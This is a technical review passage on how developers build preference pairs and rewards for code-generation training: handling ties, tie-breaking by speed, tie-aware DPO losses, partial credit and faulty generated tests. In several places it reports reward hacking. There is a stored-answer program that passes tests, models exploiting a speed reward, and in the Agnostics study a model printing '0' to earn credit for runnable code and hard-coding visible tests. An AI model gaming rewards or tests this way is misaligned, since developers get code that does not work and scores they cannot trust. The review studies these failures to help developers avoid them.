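Tied groups are wasted in GRPO too, because they contribute no gradient. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that an all-or-nothing reward is therefore least informative on the hardest problems. The tied groups still take up space in the batch, which makes its overall gradient smaller and noisier.

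*DAPO* (2025), a paper on a reinforcement-learning system for mathematics, introduced the usual fix, called dynamic sampling. The system samples 16 rollouts for each task, discards every group that is all correct or all wrong, and draws more tasks until mixed groups fill the batch. The share of tasks that the model always solved kept growing during DAPO training, so the effective batch would have kept shrinking without this step. Dynamic sampling raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain among five changes, but the developers added dynamic sampling last, so the gain may depend on the other four.

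*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, found that after accuracy peaked at around step 75, the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove the correct answers to a task and leave only inferior ones to compare. That does not fit the rule in *DAPO*, which keeps or drops all the answers in a group together, so the result may reflect a different implementation.

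Papers also disagree about how much dynamic sampling slows training. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* warns that published training curves count only the steps on which the model learns, and that there can be several times as many sampling steps (five times, for example). *DAPO* argues that the longest rollouts determine how long generation takes, so sampling extra groups need not slow training much. Its model also reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling than without it. The method remains in use, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on it.

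Training on preference pairs automatically excludes tasks where every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because each pair needs one passing and one failing attempt. But if developers build the dataset only once, this filtering is based on the starting model's success rates. By the middle of training, the model may almost always solve a task it solved half the time at sampling, and DPO still trains on that task's pair.

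### Training without pairs

KTO needs no pairs, so it can treat an all-pass task as a set of good examples and an all-fail task as a set of bad ones. If the model had produced only C, D, E and F in the median task, DPO would have had nothing to train on. KTO would have made all four less probable, including F, the correct program that timed out. If the model had produced only A and B, KTO would have made both more probable. KTO lets developers keep such tasks, but the data still lacks a comparison between passing and failing attempts at the same task.

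In *PLUM*, Zhang and colleagues compared the DPO and KTO losses. They trained with DPO on random pairs of one passing and one failing rollout, and with KTO on every rollout from the tasks that remained, including tasks with no failing rollout. Averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions, KTO scored about 0.5 to 3.7 points higher than DPO on five of six models and slightly lower on the sixth.

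In *CodeDPO*, Zhang and colleagues used the same balanced set of pairs for both losses, and DPO beat KTO on all three models they tried. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, for example, scored 59.8% on HumanEval with DPO and 54.9% with KTO. KTO's advantage in *PLUM* may therefore come from the additional rollouts it could use rather than from the loss itself. Because *PLUM* drops all-fail tasks for both losses, its results don't show whether a set of only failed attempts helps.

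### Adding harder tests

Programs that tie on one suite may differ on a larger one. Suppose the developers run A and B on a sixth test, not shown in the prompt, that expects 6 for the list [4, 8]. A passes and B fails, which creates the pair A over B, the most instructive comparison in the example. Tests of individual functions, like those of Nechnech and colleagues, can also separate two programs that pass the full suite.

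Stricter tests lower the success rate on every task, which makes easy tasks more likely to yield a preference pair and hard tasks less likely. With eight rollouts, lowering a task's success rate from 95% to 80% raises its chance of yielding a pair from 0.34 to 0.83, while lowering it from 10% to 1% reduces that chance from 0.57 to 0.08. Developers can avoid this loss by running the extra tests only on groups in which every rollout has already passed.

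Writing good extra tests takes work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with 12,275 competition problems and had a language model write ten test-input generators for each. They sampled 15 candidate tests from each generator and kept a test only if existing human solutions agreed on its output. This produced about 430,000 new correctness tests, but after further filtering only 2,723 problems remained. The agreement check matters because a wrong test would fail a correct program and turn a harmless tie into a misleading preference pair.

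Adding tests cannot help when every rollout already fails. Those rollouts need a finer grade than pass or fail, such as one that ranks C, which passes four tests, above E, which does not run.

### Breaking ties by running time

When several programs pass, developers can prefer the faster one. Gee and colleagues trained separate models on pairs of passing and failing programs, pairs of fast and slow programs, and both kinds together. They drew a new random pair for each problem in each epoch. Training on the fast-over-slow pairs produced the fastest programs. The best models reduced running time by up to 6% on MBPP, the source of the training problems, and by up to 3% on HumanEval. The pass-over-fail models tended to write somewhat slower code. Training on both kinds improved speed and correctness but did not give the best result for either.

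Training on the speed pairs also shortened the code, by up to 48% on MBPP and 23% on HumanEval for the best models. Gee and colleagues inspected the programs and found that some of the reduction came from simpler routines and faster library functions. The rest came from leaving out anything inessential, such as comments, example calls and unit tests, some of which a developer might want to keep.

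In *CodeDPO*, Zhang and colleagues built 21,000 efficiency pairs and 93,000 correctness pairs. To make the efficiency pairs, they took the program that their scoring method ranked highest for each task, treated the tests it passed as credible, and timed all the programs on those tests. They used the fastest program as the chosen one and the slowest as the rejected one. Their algorithm assigns a maximum time to any program that fails a test, so some programs labeled slow may be incorrect.

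After training on both sets of pairs, the models wrote programs that ran 1.25 to 1.45 times faster on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Between 20% and 45% of the programs were at least 10% faster than before. The average running time of Phi-2's programs on HumanEval+ fell from 0.250 to 0.172 seconds. Another model's programs took about 28% less total time to run on EffiBench, a code efficiency benchmark.

These figures have limits:

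- They cover only the problems that a model solved both before and after training, so they do not measure speed on newly solved problems or count problems that the model could no longer solve.
- Each model trained on correctness and efficiency pairs together. Without a model trained on correctness pairs alone for comparison, the speed-up cannot be credited to the efficiency pairs.
- Average times of a fraction of a second reveal little about whether the model chose an algorithm that would stay fast on large inputs.

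Timing is also noisy. Chambon and colleagues report that the original tests for their competition problems took 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second can decide which program appears faster. They cite an earlier study that measured a spurious 1.91-fold speed-up on identical code. When they timed programs on the same machines that ran the training, rerunning an unchanged program moved its rank among human solutions by 41 percentage points on average. Such noise probably does not explain the averages in *CodeDPO*, which cover many programs and five repeated evaluations. It could still mislabel individual pairs, particularly when developers pick the fastest and slowest of several programs, because extreme measurements are often partly luck.

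Chambon and colleagues added tests with much larger inputs and used only problems on which human solutions differed widely in speed. At most 3.8% of problems met that standard with the original tests, compared with 48.2% with the new ones. Their experiments used reinforcement learning, but the finding about measurement applies equally to preference pairs, because both methods depend on measuring which program is faster.

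The way speed was rewarded also mattered. Simply rewarding a shorter total running time lowered the share of correct programs by 2 to 4%. When the reward kept correctness separate, the share of the largest model's programs that were correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions rose from 30.7% to 50.4%, and its overall accuracy did not fall.

### When the fastest program is wrong

A tie-break between passing programs assumes that both are correct. In the median example, B could be as short as this:

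```python
def median(xs):
    return {6: 2, 5: 5, 10: 2.5, 12: 1, 2479: 37}[sum(xs)]
```

Function B adds up the list and uses the sum to look up a stored answer. If t5 sums to 2,479 and its median is 37, for example, B stores 37 as the answer for 2,479. B passes all five tests. Adding up a long list usually takes less time than sorting it, so B will probably run faster than A. A running-time tie-break then produces the pair B over A, which trains the model to prefer stored answers to a working method. Discarding the tie would avoid this harm. Repeating the measurement wouldn't, because B really is faster. Timing the programs on new inputs would help, because B fails on those and is excluded from the comparison.

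Breaking ties by length would also favour this version of B, whose body has one line compared with six in A. Measuring length takes little compute and has no noise, but a short program is not necessarily clear or fast.

A judge model, meaning a language model that reads and compares both programs, could recognise that B is a lookup table and choose A. In *CodeDPO*, Zhang and colleagues mention judge models only as future work, for assessing readability. Using one would lose one advantage of test-based pairs, which is that they do not depend on another model's opinion. Judges also produce ties. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) show a pair from a widely used chat dataset that lists one answer as preferred even though GPT-4 gave both 8.5 points.

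Secondary criteria are even riskier when every rollout fails. In the median task, E would probably finish first because it does not run. *LightningRL* (2026) reports a comparable problem in reinforcement learning, where the model received separate rewards for accuracy and for generating text quickly. When every answer in a group was wrong, the speed reward alone determined the ranking, which often led the model to exploit it. Although that reward measured how fast the model writes rather than how fast a program runs, the same risk applies to tie-breaking, so running time and length should decide only between programs that pass.

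### Losses that model ties

Developers can also label ties as ties in the training data, though ordinary DPO cannot represent them. If developers instead arbitrarily label one of two equal programs "chosen", the pair starts with the same weight of 0.5 as a genuine preference, and the model learns to favour that program for no reason.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace the Bradley–Terry model inside DPO with two older statistical models that allow a third outcome. Let *u* be β[*h*(*y*₁) − *h*(*y*₂)], the difference between the implied rewards of two rollouts. The model of Rao and Kupper, from 1967, assumes that a judge cannot perceive differences smaller than some threshold α. It gives

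$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(u-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(u-\alpha)\,\sigma(-u-\alpha)$$

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}+2\nu e^{-u/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-u/2}}{1+e^{-u}+2\nu e^{-u/2}}$$

Here ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. Training minimises the negative log probability of each pair's recorded outcome, whether a win or a tie.

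On a tied pair, the Rao–Kupper version scales the update by σ(α − *u*) − σ(α + *u*), where a positive value would favour *y*₁. This factor is zero when *u* is zero, meaning the model treats both rollouts alike. If *u* has risen to 1, the factor is about −0.37, so the update makes the first rollout less probable and the second more probable until the difference shrinks. Because *u* starts at zero for every pair, tied pairs have no effect until training on other pairs changes their *u*.

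Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored their quality automatically. They then formed a clear pair from the best and worst versions and a tied pair from the two with the closest scores. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse at nearly every setting. With either of the new losses, adding them gave results about as good as those of DPO on clear pairs alone and kept the model closer to its starting point.

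Guo and colleagues used a loss of the Rao–Kupper form on chat data, with mixed results. They measured how accurately a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model ranked unseen answers. When ties replaced a fifth of the pairs from one dataset, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.0% under DPO and from 77.2% to 76.4% under the new loss. On a second dataset with 17% ties, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3% under DPO but rose from 76.8% to 78.5% under the new loss.

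Neither study used code. Tied answers in the translation experiment had nearly the same measured quality, but tied programs have only received the same test results. A loss that trains the model to rate tied programs equally is appropriate for two correct ways of computing a median. It is harmful for A and B, because if pairs from other tasks have begun to teach the model to prefer general methods to stored answers, training on the tied pair pushes it back toward rating A and B equally.

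## Does partial credit make better pairs than all-or-nothing grading?

Developers can compare rollouts by pass rate, the share of tests each one passed, and form a pair whenever one rollout passed more tests than another. In the median task, A and B passed 5/5 tests, C and F passed 4/5, D passed 3/5 and E passed 0/5. Of the 15 possible comparisons among these six rollouts, 13 have a higher-scoring rollout and so produce a pair. All-or-nothing grading also produces eight of those pairs. The other five are new: C over D, C over E, D over E, F over D and F over E.

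Both programs in each new pair failed the suite, so the dispute over partial credit is about whether to train on pairs of failing programs. A still ties with B, and C still ties with F, even though F is correct and C is not.

The new pairs change what the model learns about near-misses. If the developers train on all the pairs, which start with equal weight, the initial net push on a rollout is proportional to the number of pairs in which it is chosen minus the number in which it is rejected. For C, this difference is 0 − 2 = −2 under all-or-nothing grading and 2 − 2 = 0 under the pass rate, so the net push against C disappears. For E, the difference goes from −2 to −5, so the push against it gets stronger. This helps if C is closer to a correct program than E is, but does harm if E uses the right method and is missing a bracket.

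The pass rate is attractive mainly because it yields pairs on tasks that no rollout solves. If the model had produced only C, D, E and F, DPO could still train on the five new pairs. Such tasks can be common. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found that between 60% and 70% of rollout groups typically gave no signal when they ran GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. Some developers already use partial credit to build pairs. Yin and colleagues scored programs by the tests they passed and paired the highest scorer with the lowest among those that compiled, which gave 3,868 pairs. *CodeDPO* also ranks programs by the tests they pass.

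### A direct test with DPO

In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared partial-credit and all-or-nothing pairs under DPO, using programs and tests written by Llama 3.1 8B. In the first round, only 45% of the examples had a program that passed all the generated tests, so they instead required the chosen program to pass more tests than the rejected one and to exceed a minimum pass rate, which they varied.

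| Chosen program passes | Pairs | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one test | 25,525 | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| more than half | 20,457 | 37.0% | 25.8% |
| more than three quarters | 13,158 | 40.8% | 26.2% |
| all tests | 12,525 | 40.8% | 26.0% |
| (no DPO) | – | 38.6% | 24.9% |

The loosest rule doubled the number of pairs and left the model worse than it was before DPO. The three-quarters rule did no harm, but it added only 633 pairs, about 5%, which is too few to show much about whether partial credit helps or hurts.

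The loose rule may look worse here than it would with trustworthy tests. The model wrote its own tests, so when a program passes 40% of them, the program or the tests may be wrong. Lin and colleagues used the threshold to judge whether a suite was reliable. Their experiment shows that many extra pairs of doubtful quality can cancel the benefit of the good ones, but it cannot show whether bad tests or misleading partial credit was responsible. Reinforcement learning on established test suites provides better evidence on that question.

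### Pass rate as a reward

Li and colleagues trained three models separately with an all-or-nothing reward and with the pass rate as the reward, keeping everything else the same. They used GRPO for all three. For one model they also used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task. The training set held 3,521 tasks from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, and the test set held 403 later ones. The table gives the average over the test set, with the all-or-nothing result first.

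| Starting model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9% | 57.6 / 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8% | 58.8 / 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2% | 59.1 / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8% | 30.5 / 28.8% |

Pass@1 barely differed between the two rewards, except for Qwen3-4B, which did clearly better with the all-or-nothing reward. Average pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 programs passes every test, was lower with the pass-rate reward in all four settings, by seven to nine tasks out of 403. Any one of these gaps could be noise, but four in the same direction are harder to dismiss, even though the settings share their test tasks and two share a starting model.

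Using the pass rate as the reward sped up early learning under GRPO, but the advantage disappeared as training continued. It also didn't help the models solve new tasks. The two DeepSeek models trained with GRPO had the same result on 97% of the training tasks, and each solved about half of the 97 tasks where their results differed.

Two variants did no better. Giving harder tests more weight produced 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards produced 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly the same as the all-or-nothing result.

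*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, describes a similar trade-off in reinforcement learning. Over 250 steps with a 24-billion-parameter model, training with a reward proportional to the tests passed discarded a third as much data as training with an all-or-nothing reward, but the resulting model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench.

### Why more tests passed can mean a worse program

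Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass rate adds little information because programs tend to pass or fail all the tests together. Among the groups that gave any signal, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the rollouts had a rate strictly between 0 and 1. So they examined the direction of the updates.

For this they took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and found 392 tasks on which no rollout in the group passed everything, but for which the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 could supply a correct program *y*\*. They applied one small GRPO update to the checkpoint and measured how much the log-probability of *y*\* changed. For a small step of size η, this change is approximately

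$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\,\langle g_i, g^*\rangle$$

where *A_i* is the score that GRPO gives to rollout *i*, and *g_i* and *g*\* are the gradients of the log-probabilities of that rollout and of *y*\*. The inner product is large when making rollout *i* more probable also makes *y*\* more probable. Partial credit therefore helps only if the rollouts with positive scores are, in this sense, closer to the correct program than those with negative scores.

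The measured changes clustered close to zero. When Li and colleagues added a reworded copy of *y*\* to the group, the same kind of update noticeably raised the probability of *y*\*. They also tested rollouts one at a time on 20 tasks and found that, in many groups, some rollouts raised the probability of *y*\* and others lowered it, so the effects largely cancelled. The probe follows only one correct program, written by another model, so it could have missed an increase in the probability of some other correct program.

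To find out why the rollouts pushed the model in different directions, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failing program with the correct one and classify the error. A failing program counted as helpful if it was close to the correct one and a small patch would plausibly repair it. It counted as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic, overfitted to the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 tasks, 318 had both kinds of program. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of the 392 tasks (57.4%), GRPO gave a positive score to at least one harmful program and a negative score to at least one helpful one.

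These labels come from a language model, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with other prompts and with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The share of tasks in which a harmful program ranked first stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share with conflicting scores varied much more, falling to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4 and to 21.7% when DeepSeek-R1 used a stricter definition of "harmful". Conflicts clearly occur, but 57.4% is the highest estimate.

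One of their examples shows how a poor method can pass most of a suite. The task is to replace each entry in a grid of whole numbers with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One program multiplies the entire grid together without reducing the result, then divides by each entry. The product becomes so large that the program times out on large grids, but it still passes 84% of the tests because most of them are small. Another program reduces the product as it goes but contains a logical error and passes fewer tests. Li and colleagues judged it the more useful starting point.

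Wang and colleagues argue that this imbalance is normal. They ran Qwen3-8B on TACO, a large collection of programming problems, and called a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy before training began. A raw pass rate therefore mostly measures how a program does on tests that the model's programs already usually pass.

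Their worked example has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while another passes 50 easy and 5 hard. The pass rates are 82% and 50%. Giving each hard test about four and a half times the weight of an easy one does not reverse the order, because there are so many easy tests: the scores are 13.5 and 10.9. To correct for the number of tests as well as their difficulty, Wang and colleagues use the weight

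$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)+\delta}$$

Here ρ_j is the share of the model's programs that pass test *j*, α sets how strongly the weight favours hard tests, $\hat N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests are similarly difficult, and δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The scores become 0.14 and 0.41, and the program that passes hard tests now ranks first.

In reinforcement learning, this version of partial credit beat all-or-nothing grading. Given up to four attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B solved 31.6% of a set of Codeforces competition problems after ordinary GRPO, 29.4% after training on the raw pass rate alone, and 37.6% after training on the reweighted rate alone. Combining the reweighted rate with an all-or-nothing reward raised this to 40.4%. Some of that gain doesn't come from partial credit, because the combined method also gives less reward to solutions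 that take more attempts. With that change and a different scaling of the scores, the model solved 34.7% without partial credit. When the model had only one attempt per problem, the combined method beat GRPO by just 1.3 points on average over the benchmarks.

The raw pass rate did slightly better than all-or-nothing GRPO on HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench Hard, and worse on the other three benchmarks in that comparison. Together with the results of Li and colleagues, this suggests that the raw pass rate is roughly neutral to somewhat harmful as a reward, and that better weights can make partial credit useful.

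Small details of the scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. *RefineRL* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for competition problems, counts only the tests that a program passes before its first failure, divides by the size of the suite and squares the result. Squaring preserves order, so it doesn't affect pairs, but ignoring passes after the first failure can. If the median tests run in order from t1 to t5, C fails at t3 and gets credit for two tests, D fails at t4 and gets three, and F fails at t5 and gets four. The pair C over D becomes D over C, so the model learns to prefer returning the mean. The same rule correctly breaks the tie between C and F in favour of F, but both changes result from the arbitrary order of the tests.

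### What carries over to pairs

The misranking carries over, because it depends only on which tests each rollout passes. For a single pair at the start of DPO training, the formula for the probe becomes

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\eta\beta}{2}\,\big(\langle g_w, g^*\rangle - \langle g_l, g^*\rangle\big)$$

where *g_w* and *g_l* belong to the chosen and rejected programs. A pair that prefers the slow grid program to the repairable one is likely to have the wrong sign. If developers take the highest and lowest scorers from each group, as Yin and colleagues did, then on unsolved tasks like those in the probe the chosen program would often use the wrong method. GRPO at least averages over 16 rollouts, so that mistaken and useful pushes partly cancel within the task. With one pair per task, a mistaken pair meets no such opposition.

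Results that depend on the size of the reward do not carry over to preference pairs. In the median task, the average pass rate is 0.7 and C's is 0.8, so GRPO gives C a score of about +0.29 and makes it more probable, although it is wrong. Training on all 13 pairs gives C no net push at first. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem in which two programs pass the same 90 easy tests and one also passes a hard test. Even when hard tests carry extra weight, GRPO can give both programs negative scores, because the many easy tests raise the group's average. A pair compares the two programs directly, so the one that passes the extra test is preferred under any positive weights.

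It is less clear whether the early speed-up would carry over to DPO. Developers usually sample pairs from the starting model and train on them briefly, which resembles the early phase when pass-rate grading was ahead. However, the speed-up was weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that it came from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences between failing programs when full passes are rare. DPO has no such step, so it may not learn faster from partial credit.

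When code already mostly works, the easy tests include every test that passed before the model changed anything. *CodeLift* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to issues in existing repositories, found that a pass-rate reward changed 3.7 times as much, on average, for patches that broke more groups of tests than they fixed as for patches that fixed more than they broke. With pairs, the size of the drop in reward would not matter, but an edit that does nothing would still rank above one that fixes the reported bug and breaks two other tests.

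### Credit for merely running

Some developers give credit even earlier, for code that runs at all. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to write in less common programming languages, where many programs fail before they print anything. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3 4B to write Lua, giving a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for code that finished without an error but gave a wrong answer.

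The reward for running rose faster during training than the reward for solving the task. In the outputs that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues inspected, the model often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0". On held-out Codeforces problems, the two models trained with partial credit scored 13.3% and 15.6%, against 24.8% for a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward. On a Lua version of LiveCodeBench, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, against 23.0%. The second gap may be partly noise, because two all-or-nothing runs from the search for training settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

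Printing a fixed string such as "0" can have a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. Suppose an honest attempt solves the task with probability *p* and crashes or times out with probability *c*. Its expected reward is *p* + 0.2(1 − *p* − *c*), while the fixed string always gets 0.2. The honest attempt's expected reward is lower whenever *c* is more than four times *p*. If the model never solves the task, this is true whenever an honest attempt has any chance of crashing or timing out.

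Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the prompt, and the models tended to hard-code those tests. The researchers settled on all-or-nothing grading.

With pairs, the equivalent mistake is preferring D, which prints 0, to E, which crashed while attempting a real solution. If the starting model writes programs like D at all, the correct program is still preferred to them on a solved task. Unsolved tasks, which partial credit is supposed to help with, have no correct program to rank above them.

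*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) reports a more favourable result for this kind of credit, using PPO. Its reward gives 0.2 to code that parses, 0.4 to code that runs and 0.6 to code that prints anything, and only the remaining 0.4 depends on tests passed. After extended training, 60% of the model's programs parsed, compared with 45% after supervised training alone. But this is weak evidence that the model learned to solve problems, because the evaluation had 20 prompts and a program passed at least one test on only one of them. There was also no matching run with an all-or-nothing reward.

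### Credit for parts of a program

The pass rate divides credit by test, but developers can also divide it by function. Nechnech and colleagues do this in a method called STEP-KTODER. It builds on KTO, so it does not use pairs. The data come from four steps:

1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrites a known correct solution as several functions. The rewrite must still pass the original suite.
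2. The same model proposes four to six small inputs for each function. Running the correct function supplies the expected outputs, so the model cannot introduce a wrong answer at this point.
3. The model in training receives the program with the function bodies removed and fills them in, eight times per task.
4. The original suite grades each whole program. Each function then goes alone into the correct program, where its own tests grade it without interference from the model's other functions.

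From each task they keep at most one passing and one failing program. Let *o* be 1 if the whole program passes and 0 if it fails, and let *z_i* be the same label for function *i*. The log-ratio *h_i* is the part of the program's log-ratio *h* that comes from the tokens of that function. With the default settings, the loss for one rollout is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big[1-v(h,o)\big] + \lambda_{\text{step}}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big[1-v(h_i,z_i)\big]$$

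where *n* is the number of functions and the sum covers those with usable tests. The term *v* is the same value as in ordinary KTO, but with separate reference points for whole programs and for functions. The constant λ_step is 1 by default. If fewer than two functions have labels, the method uses only the first term.

Suppose C consists of one function that sorts the list and another that picks the median from the result. C fails the suite, so the first term makes all of it less probable. The second term makes the sorting function more probable and the picking function less probable. The pair A over C gives no such signal about sorting.

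Testing each function separately locates most of the faults in failing programs. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions, replaced the failing functions with correct versions, and ran the original suite again. This repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed their tests repaired 1.2%. Function tests do miss some faults. In one case, the only surviving test for a function used an empty input, so every function passed although the program was wrong.

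The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on BigCodeBench Hard, a set of 148 difficult programming tasks, and on LiveCodeBench. Most of the conflicts are passing programs that contain a failing function.

| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | Tasks solved | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 15 | 10.0% |
| DPO on whole programs | 11.5% | 17 | 11.2% |
| KTO on whole programs | 11.5% | 17 | 11.6% |
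| Function labels, conflicts masked | 11.5% | 17 | 11.9% |
| Function labels, conflicts kept | 12.8% | 19 | 12.7% |
| Function labels from a judge model | 9.5% | 14 | 11.2% |

Keeping the conflicts raised the score on BigCodeBench Hard from 11.5% to 12.8%, a small gain of two tasks out of 148. The full method solved more of these tasks than ordinary KTO with all three training seeds, so the gain is probably not luck in training. On the easier benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, the method made almost no difference for this model.

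Conflicts between a program's label and its functions' labels probably matter because they give the model information that the whole-program label cannot. When the labels all match, the second term pushes in the same direction as the first and only changes where in the program the push falls. In one example, a task-scheduling program passed its suite even though one function left the number of tasks out of a maximum and so gave too low an answer on some inputs. All-or-nothing grading would treat the whole program as a good example, but the function tests caught the error.

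With function labels but no whole-program term, the model scored 10.0% on BigCodeBench Hard, no better than before training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, partial credit also worked best alongside an all-or-nothing reward.

Pairs can also give a form of local credit. Target-DPO takes pairs from debugging records and concentrates the update on the code that changed. In the comparison by Nechnech and colleagues, it reached 10.8% on BigCodeBench Hard and 11.2% on LiveCodeBench. It used a different dataset of 59,000 pairs, so the comparison does not show whether the use of pairs or the data limited its scores.

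The last row of the table tests whether running the functions is necessary. Nechnech and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini each function and its tests and asked it to predict whether the function would pass. On 88,469 functions, the predictions agreed with the actual results 73.2% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini recognised 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones. The 73.2% figure corresponds to equal numbers of passing and failing functions, but the training set had about 2.5 passing functions for every failing one, and at that ratio the agreement would be about 64%. A model trained on GPT-5.4 mini's labels solved 14 tasks on BigCodeBench Hard, one fewer than the same model without preference training.

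## How are pairs built when the tests themselves may be wrong?

Most collections of programming instructions come without tests. Competition problems have careful test suites, but *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that for most problems the human-written tests are proprietary. Developers who want pairs for thousands of tasks therefore often ask a language model to write the tests. When a program fails one of these tests, either the program or the test may be wrong.

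### How generated tests go wrong

Three errors are common, and each affects pairs differently. The median task shows how:

- A wrong expected answer. A test expects 3 as the median of [1,2,3,4]. Program A, which is correct, returns 2.5 and fails. Program C, which takes the middle element whatever the length, returns 3 and passes. The resulting pair is C over A, the reverse of the truth.
- A missing edge case. Every test uses a list of odd length, so A and C both pass, and C can become the chosen program in a pair.
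- A mismatched function name. The test calls `find_median` and the program defines `median`. The program fails whatever it computes, so the label depends on a name that the task never specified.

In *DSTC*, Liu and colleagues avoided the third error by including the function name in the prompt while the model wrote programs and tests. They removed the name from the prompt before training to prevent overfitting.

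Estimates of how often generated tests are wrong vary with the model and with what counts as an error. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports that the share of invalid unit tests is often 34–62%. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found 72.1% of 14,320 generated tests usable, and one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote 59% of the unusable ones. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) ran generated suites against HumanEval's correct programs and counted 151 errors, many caused by incorrect expected return values. Weak tests are harder to notice because they don't produce failures. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 16.3% for the MBPP tests that a model wrote for itself in Reflexion, a method for revising programs after testing them.

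Liu and colleagues checked the dataset behind StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, which consists of the model's own responses, filtered with the model's own tests. They used DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model with 236 billion parameters, and found that only 48% of the responses were correct. This figure is approximate because the larger model also makes mistakes.

### Keeping tests that a reference solution passes

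In *PLUM*, Zhang and colleagues check each set of tests against a solution written with it:

1. GPT-4 receives a programming question and writes, in a single answer, an analysis, a reference solution, starter code and a few tests. The developers request three such answers per question, or six for the more complex instructions.
2. They run each reference solution on the tests from the same answer. If it fails, they discard both.
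3. The remaining tests, three to five per question on average, grade the rollouts of the model in training. A rollout must pass all of them to become a chosen program. The reference solution plays no further part.

GPT-4's reference solution passed GPT-4's own tests in 63.8% of cases for the OSS-Instruct instruction dataset, 45.7% for ShareGPT and 42.4% for Evol-Instruct. When it failed, the error may have been in the solution rather than the tests.

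This filter catches simple mistakes, such as an arithmetic error in an expected answer or a mismatched name, because the solution is unlikely to contain the same mistake. It misses misunderstandings that affect both the test and the solution. If GPT-4 writes program C as its reference solution and then writes a test that expects 3 for [1,2,3,4], the test passes the filter and is used to grade every rollout. Weak tests also get through, since almost any solution passes them.

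The prompt has GPT-4 write its solution before the tests, which makes shared errors more likely. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models. For each task, they took a wrong program that failed as few of the reference tests as possible, then had the same model write new tests. A fault counted as detected if the wrong program failed a new test that the correct program passed. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation after the wrong program. Asking the model to reason step by step did not close the gap. Both kinds of test ran nearly all of the program's lines, so Konstantinou and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the tests' expected answers.

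*PLUM* could reduce this risk by requesting the tests in a separate conversation and using the solution only to check them. *MineValiCoder* (2026), a method for choosing among programs at the time of use, checks a test by hiding its expected output and asking the model to work it out again from the task and the input. This should also remove random slips, but a model that misreads the task will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

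### Letting programs and tests score each other

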